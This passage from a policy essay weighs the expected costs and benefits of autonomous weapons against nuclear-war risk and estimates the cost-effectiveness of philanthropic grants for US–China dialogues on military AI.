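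RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says that existing research suggests uncrewed weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but that the impact remains unclear. Bogosian pointed out that body armour also saves soldiers and so might also make war easier to start, yet nobody argues against it for that reason. The comparison is partly fair, but uncrewed weapons could let a government fight without risking any of its own people, which body armour has never done.

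He also argued that machines might fight more carefully than soldiers because they don't get angry or tired. An army will only buy a weapon that can tell its own troops from the enemy, and he thought such a weapon could also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. Relying on uniforms works less well against fighters who don't wear them, as in most of the insurgencies he discussed.

Bogosian's best attempt at measuring the effect concerns the Phalanx gun, which has killed two people in accidents. Four American ships carrying the gun suffered attacks or collisions that killed 71 of their roughly 1,000 crew members. He estimated that replacing the ships' nine Phalanxes with eighteen manual guns would have added 36 sailors, and that about 2.5 of them would have died if they were killed at the same rate as the rest of the crew. The gun therefore probably prevented more deaths than it caused,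 but only by about half a death, and the result depends on how many manual guns each ship would have needed.

### Adding the risk of nuclear war

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre argued that a small change in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh all of this. He took estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of such a war over the next few decades and assumed it would kill between one and seven billion people. He supposed that autonomous weapons increased the chance by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%.

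At the low end, the extra deaths are 0.5% × 10% × 1 billion, or 500,000. At the high end they are 20% × 10% × 7 billion, or 140 million, which Aguirre rounded to 150 million.

Aguirre also estimated the economic cost at $0.1–10 trillion, but his inputs give $0.5–20 trillion. He assumed that a nuclear war would destroy about a quadrillion dollars of economic output, roughly ten years of the world's production, and the corrected range is a tenth of 0.5–20% of that. He called the quadrillion a "super rough estimate", so the error matters little to his argument.

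He compared the extra nuclear deaths with the number of soldiers' lives that machines might save in a single war, which he estimated at tens of thousands at most. If machines save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the expected extra deaths equal the lives saved once the machines raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points.

Bogosian replied that the lives saved would add up over many wars. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. He agreed that a 10% increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought 10% too pessimistic. He also noted that the middle of Aguirre's range was closer to its low end, since raising a 10% chance of a war that killed four billion people by a tenth would give 40 million extra expected deaths.

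The disagreement is therefore about how large an increase in nuclear risk would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. The proportional increase that would do so is 650,000 divided by the deaths already expected from nuclear war.

| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Relative increase that cancels the lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 5 million | 13% |
| 5% | 3 billion | 150 million | 0.4% |
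| 10% | 4 billion | 400 million | 0.16% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.05% |

At Aguirre's low end, autonomous weapons would still be slightly beneficial even with the 10% increase in the chance of war that he assumes. In every other row, an increase far too small to measure would make them harmful. In the 5% case, a rise in the chance of war from 5% to about 5.02% would be enough.

Bogosian's estimate of the benefit is out of date, because wars have become deadlier. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted roughly 130,000 battle-related deaths in 2024. Preventing a quarter of that number each year for thirty years would save about 975,000 lives, which raises the break-even increase in the 5% case to 0.65%. But a reduction of a quarter is optimistic. If half of the dead are soldiers, it would require replacing half of all soldiers at once, on every side of every war, including in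 armies and rebel groups that can barely afford rifles.

The number of deaths in a nuclear war matters more. A commenter reminded Aguirre that experts don't agree about nuclear winter, which accounts for many of the deaths in the highest estimates. If the war killed 285 million people, the toll expected from the 1962 American war plan, a 5% chance of war would mean about 14 million expected deaths. Autonomous weapons would then have to raise that risk by about 4.6% to cancel Bogosian's original 650,000.

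Aguirre didn't derive his 10% increase from evidence, and we can't estimate a number from the experiments and incidents described earlier either. They also leave some doubt about whether autonomous weapons raise the risk of nuclear war, since losing machines may provoke less anger than losing soldiers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the weapons raise the risk by 1% and a 40% chance that they lower it by 1%. The expected increase is 0.2%, or 300,000 deaths in the 5% case, so the weapons would still save lives overall. If the chances are 75% and 25%, the expected increase is 0.5%, or 750,000 deaths, and the weapons would cause more deaths than they prevent.

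Bogosian ended the exchange by conceding that the risk of escalation to nuclear war was "much more important than some of these direct impacts". But he still thought the weapons would save soldiers in a large conventional war, and perhaps even in a nuclear war that spared cities, and he didn't concede that they were harmful on balance.

Even if autonomous weapons are harmful, campaigning against them may not be worthwhile. Aguirre's estimate covered all types of autonomous weapons, many more than his institute's treaty would ban. A treaty that removed a hundredth of the added nuclear risk would be worth a hundredth of his estimate, even if every government obeyed it.

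### What a grant has to achieve

The value of a grant depends on five quantities:

lives saved per dollar = (expected deaths from the danger × share of the danger that a policy would remove × chance that the grant brings the policy about − expected deaths the grant might cause) ÷ cost

CNAS received two grants totaling $200,000 for its work on an autonomous incidents agreement. Effective altruists often compare such grants with the best global-health charities, which can save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $200,000 would save 40 people, so the CNAS grants would have to prevent 40 expected deaths to match those charities.

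A 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills three billion people amounts to 150 million expected deaths. The grants therefore need to reduce the risk by 40 parts in 150 million, or about three in ten million. They would need to reduce it by eight in a million at Aguirre's low end and by three in a hundred million at his high end.

The $5,000 benchmark needs occasional updating. In recent years GiveWell, which evaluates global-health charities, has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500. To match that, the CNAS grants would have to prevent 36 to 57 deaths. This range hardly affects the conclusion, because the other inputs are uncertain by factors of hundreds.

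Three in ten million sounds so easy that almost any grant would pass. Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easier to judge. The following inputs are guesses, chosen only to show how the steps combine:

1. A third of the nuclear risk comes from war between the United States and China, which leaves 50 million expected deaths.
2. Accidents between uncrewed ships and aircraft account for 1% of that, or 500,000.
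3. An incidents agreement would prevent a tenth of those, or 50,000.
4. The grants must then have at least a 1 in 1,250 chance of bringing about the agreement.

That seems achievable for a workshop attended by officials who could help negotiate an agreement. But if accidents account for 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, and an agreement would prevent a hundredth of them instead of a tenth, it would prevent only 500 expected deaths, and the grants would need an 8% chance of success. Nobody has evidence that rules out either set of guesses.

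Counting only deaths within a fixed period can also overstate a grant's value. An agreement that lasts ten years protects people for only a third of the thirty-year period Bogosian and Aguirre used. The estimate should include only benefits that would not have happened without the grants. If CNAS would have found another donor, or the two navies would have written the same rules two years later, most of the benefit should not be counted.

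### Grants that might do harm

The expected value is much lower if a grant could make war more likely. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of reducing the risk by a given amount and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a tenth (55% minus 45%) of what it would be if the project were certain to help. With those odds, the CNAS grants would have to change the risk by about three in a million instead of three in ten million.

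If a grant has a 45% chance of helping and a 55% chance of doing equal harm, it does harm in expectation. Larger stakes increase that expected harm, so a donor can't justify such a grant by pointing out how terrible a nuclear war would be.

Possible harm could reduce the expected value of a treaty campaign more than that of a workshop. Bogosian thought the campaign might weaken democracies relative to their rivals, and if he is right, the harm could be about as large as the hoped-for benefit. A workshop is more likely to have no effect. If it has a 10% chance of helping, a 1% chance of doing equal harm and otherwise no effect, the possible harm reduces its expected value by only a tenth.

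Unofficial talks can cause harm in several ways, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. A government could use them to spread false information, for instance by exaggerating its weapons, which might speed up the arms race the talks were meant to slow. Badly run talks could also interfere with official diplomacy. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers keep governments informed, ask for evidence of surprising claims and debrief participants. It thinks the benefits often outweigh the risks but gives no probabilities for either.

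### How funders judge the grants

Founders Pledge doesn't appear to have published an estimate of lives saved per dollar for its work on military AI. When it assesses a dialogue, it considers whether the subject is important, whether the organisers can attract influential people, and whether what the participants learn will reach officials. Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, a profile of the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, describes the fund's grants as "high-leverage hits-based interventions". A hits-based funder expects most grants to achieve little and hopes that a few will achieve enough to justify them all.

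Hits-based giving is a reasonable response to a low chance of success, but it makes a funder's judgment hard to check. Ten grants in a row might fail because the funder chose badly or because it expected nine in ten to fail. Outsiders can still check whether a funder said beforehand what success would look like. Founders Pledge did so for the CNAS grants. It wrote after the workshop that the ideas "need to be implemented", and so far neither government has implemented them.

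Founders Pledge reports that, in its own grants, a dialogue session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. It argues that this compares well with funding research papers, op-eds and roundtables to reach the same officials indirectly. It also defends spending on good hotels and business-class flights, because senior people may not come otherwise and the frankest conversations often happen at the bar. A cheaper dialogue could therefore be worse value if no senior people attended.

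The most striking example in Founders Pledge's review dates from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American official told the organization that China had conveyed this fear through unofficial dialogues. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. If the account is right, talks that cost a few hundred thousand dollars carried an urgent warning between two nuclear powers.

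This account rests on one anonymous source, though. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's 2021 book *Peril* says that American intelligence had detected the same fear, so the reassuring call might have happened anyway. In that case, the dialogues would still have had some value as a second channel, but much less than as the only one.

The statistical evidence is no stronger. Founders Pledge cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt that found official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it, but warns readers not to rely heavily on such correlations. Unofficial talks may be more common when the two sides already want a settlement, in which case they would be correlated with success without causing it.

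Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes the fund's $200,000 grant to INHR, which runs talks between American and Chinese experts, as supporting "one of the most cost-effective approaches" to the dangers of AI combined with biotechnology. The report gives no figure to support this. The claim may be true, but a donor couldn't use it to choose between INHR and another project.

### Did the talks lead to the Biden–Xi statement?

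Founders Pledge says it is "proud to have funded" the US–China dialogues on AI that "preceded" the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch and the American law that followed. It says the statement "didn't appear from nowhere" but came from years of patient work. Founders Pledge thus suggests, but doesn't quite claim, that the dialogues helped bring about the statement.

The fact that unofficial talks came before the two presidents' statement is very weak evidence that the talks influenced it. Brookings and Tsinghua had been holding their dialogue since 2019, and other groups were running similar talks, so some talks would have come first whenever the presidents issued a statement and whatever their reasons.

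Other causes could also explain the presidents' statement. The United States had already announced a policy of human control in 2022, and American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The law is an even weaker example, because senators had proposed a stricter version in 2023, before the statement.

The dates allow for some influence. Founders Pledge lists a $200,000 grant to Pacific Forum for US–China nuclear dialogues in September 2023, fourteen months before the statement. Chinese participants in those talks reportedly assured the Americans that China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan. The talks evidently covered serious nuclear questions, but no public record shows that the promise on AI began there.

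Better evidence would be a draft from one of the dialogues that contained the promise before either government adopted it, or a negotiator's account of where the idea came from. Historians have such evidence for Pugwash, a series of conferences between Western and Soviet scientists during the Cold War. When the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, Pugwash participants proposed sealed seismic detectors. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. But the governments never used the detectors, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

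Founders Pledge is more careful in its review of dialogues than in its essay for donors. In the review, it says that self-promotion makes some claims about Track II talks hard to evaluate, and it concludes that nobody can confidently credit the Pugwash conferences with helping Henry Kissinger see an opening to China.

On a rough calculation, the cost per life saved depends heavily on how much the Biden–Xi statement reduced the risk of nuclear war. Suppose it reduced the risk by one part in 100,000, a small effect because neither government seems to have been planning to automate its launches. In the 5% case, that would prevent 1,500 expected deaths. If the dialogues had a 10% chance of causing the statement, and Founders Pledge's money was responsible for a tenth of their influence, the money would have prevented 15 of those expected deaths. A $200,000 grant would then have cost about $13,000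 per life saved, which is worse than the global-health benchmark. If the statement reduced the risk by one part in 10,000 instead, the cost would fall to about $1,300.

### How neglected the field is

Philanthropists give only $1–4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*. That total covers talks on every subject, so dialogues on military AI must receive less. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for drones and drone defences is at least 18,000 times as large.

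The gap is large, but it is weak evidence of what another dollar would do. A field can be short of money because donors have overlooked it or because they have examined it and found nothing that works. Governments also pay diplomats and military officers to do much of the same work, so private grants are only part of the world's spending on avoiding accidental war.

Funding doesn't seem to be the only constraint on this work. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave away $1.68 million in 2025, but Founders Pledge reports that it had about $7.5 million available that December, more than four times as much. It planned to spend most of this over the following quarters. A new donation might therefore go unspent for some time before the fund finds a suitable project.

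Other evidence points to a lack of funding. In 2025 Founders Pledge and several partners asked for proposals to reduce nuclear dangers. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, they received nearly 500 applications and funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million. Some of the rejected projects must have been weak, but it would be surprising if only one in forty deserved support.

The treaty campaign is less neglected than the talks. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million in 2021, so it could probably expand its weapons campaign without new donors.

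None of the fund's ten grants in 2025 was mainly about autonomous weapons. Six, worth about $930,000 in total, went to dialogues on nuclear weapons, biotechnology, advanced AI and related subjects. The largest grant, $400,000, paid for research on how to end a nuclear war after it has begun. Founders Pledge still lists confidence-building measures for military AI among its priorities, but it has shifted its funding towards nuclear weapons and more advanced AI.

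### Compared with nuclear risk and AI safety

That shift is consistent with the arithmetic. If military AI accounts for 1% of the risk of nuclear war, reducing the whole risk by a given percentage saves a hundred times as many people as reducing the AI part by the same percentage. Research on ending nuclear wars could help whether the war began with a drone, a false alarm or a deliberate invasion.

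Work on military AI can still compete with nuclear work generally if it is neglected enough. Suppose foundations spend $50 million a year on nuclear risk, about what they gave at the start of the decade, and $1 million on its military-AI part. If doubling the budget removes the same share of either problem, an extra dollar removes fifty times as large a share of the AI problem. If military AI accounts for 1% of nuclear risk, that dollar does half as much good there as in nuclear work generally. At 2%, the two are equal. Donors who disagree about which to fund may be disagreeing about whether military AI accounts for 1% or 5% of the risk.

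Bogosian thought anyone campaigning against autonomous weapons should at least show that these weapons deserve more attention than other new ones, such as hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons. Aguirre agreed that other technologies deserved more attention, and added engineered biological weapons to the list, but said this was no reason to ignore autonomous weapons. That is true, but a donor with a fixed budget still has to choose which of these problems to fund.

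AI safety is a larger and faster-growing field, and its private funding probably exceeds $100 million a year. Some people who work in it consider war more than a side issue. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance about several ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects), including a war made worse by AI. The respondents disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and none clearly dominated. This supports spending something on reducing the risk of war, but the survey covered AI in general, so it doesn't single out autonomous weapons.

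### Counting future generations

The calculations so far have counted only people alive at the time of a war. Some effective altruists, known as longtermists, also give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. Founders Pledge designed its fund to appeal to both longtermists and other donors.

The extra weight can greatly change the numbers. Suppose a nuclear war that killed three billion people had one chance in a thousand of leading to human extinction, and that 100 trillion people would otherwise have lived in the future. The expected loss would then include 100 billion future lives on top of the three billion deaths. The $200,000 of grants would break even if they reduced the risk of war by about eight parts in a billion, instead of three in ten million. Many philosophers reject counting future lives this way, because they don't think that failing to bring a person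 into existence is as bad as letting someone die.

Military AI matters more to people who accept longtermism, but it may rank lower among their priorities, because longtermist reasoning favours work on whatever is most likely to cause extinction. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human aims. On his figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, yet it receives only a few times as much private money. A longtermist who trusted these figures would usually fund AI safety first, and would value work on autonomous weapons mainly for anything it taught governments about controlling more powerful systems.

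Longtermists might also worry about different effects of the weapons. One commenter on Aguirre's essay thought that a worldwide dictatorship that lasted indefinitely might be about as likely as some other catastrophes people fear. If autonomous weapons help autocrats stay in power without popular support, he suggested, this could be one of their most troubling consequences. A donor who agreed might put rules on domestic use ahead of an incidents agreement, even though a war between nuclear powers would kill far more people in the short run.
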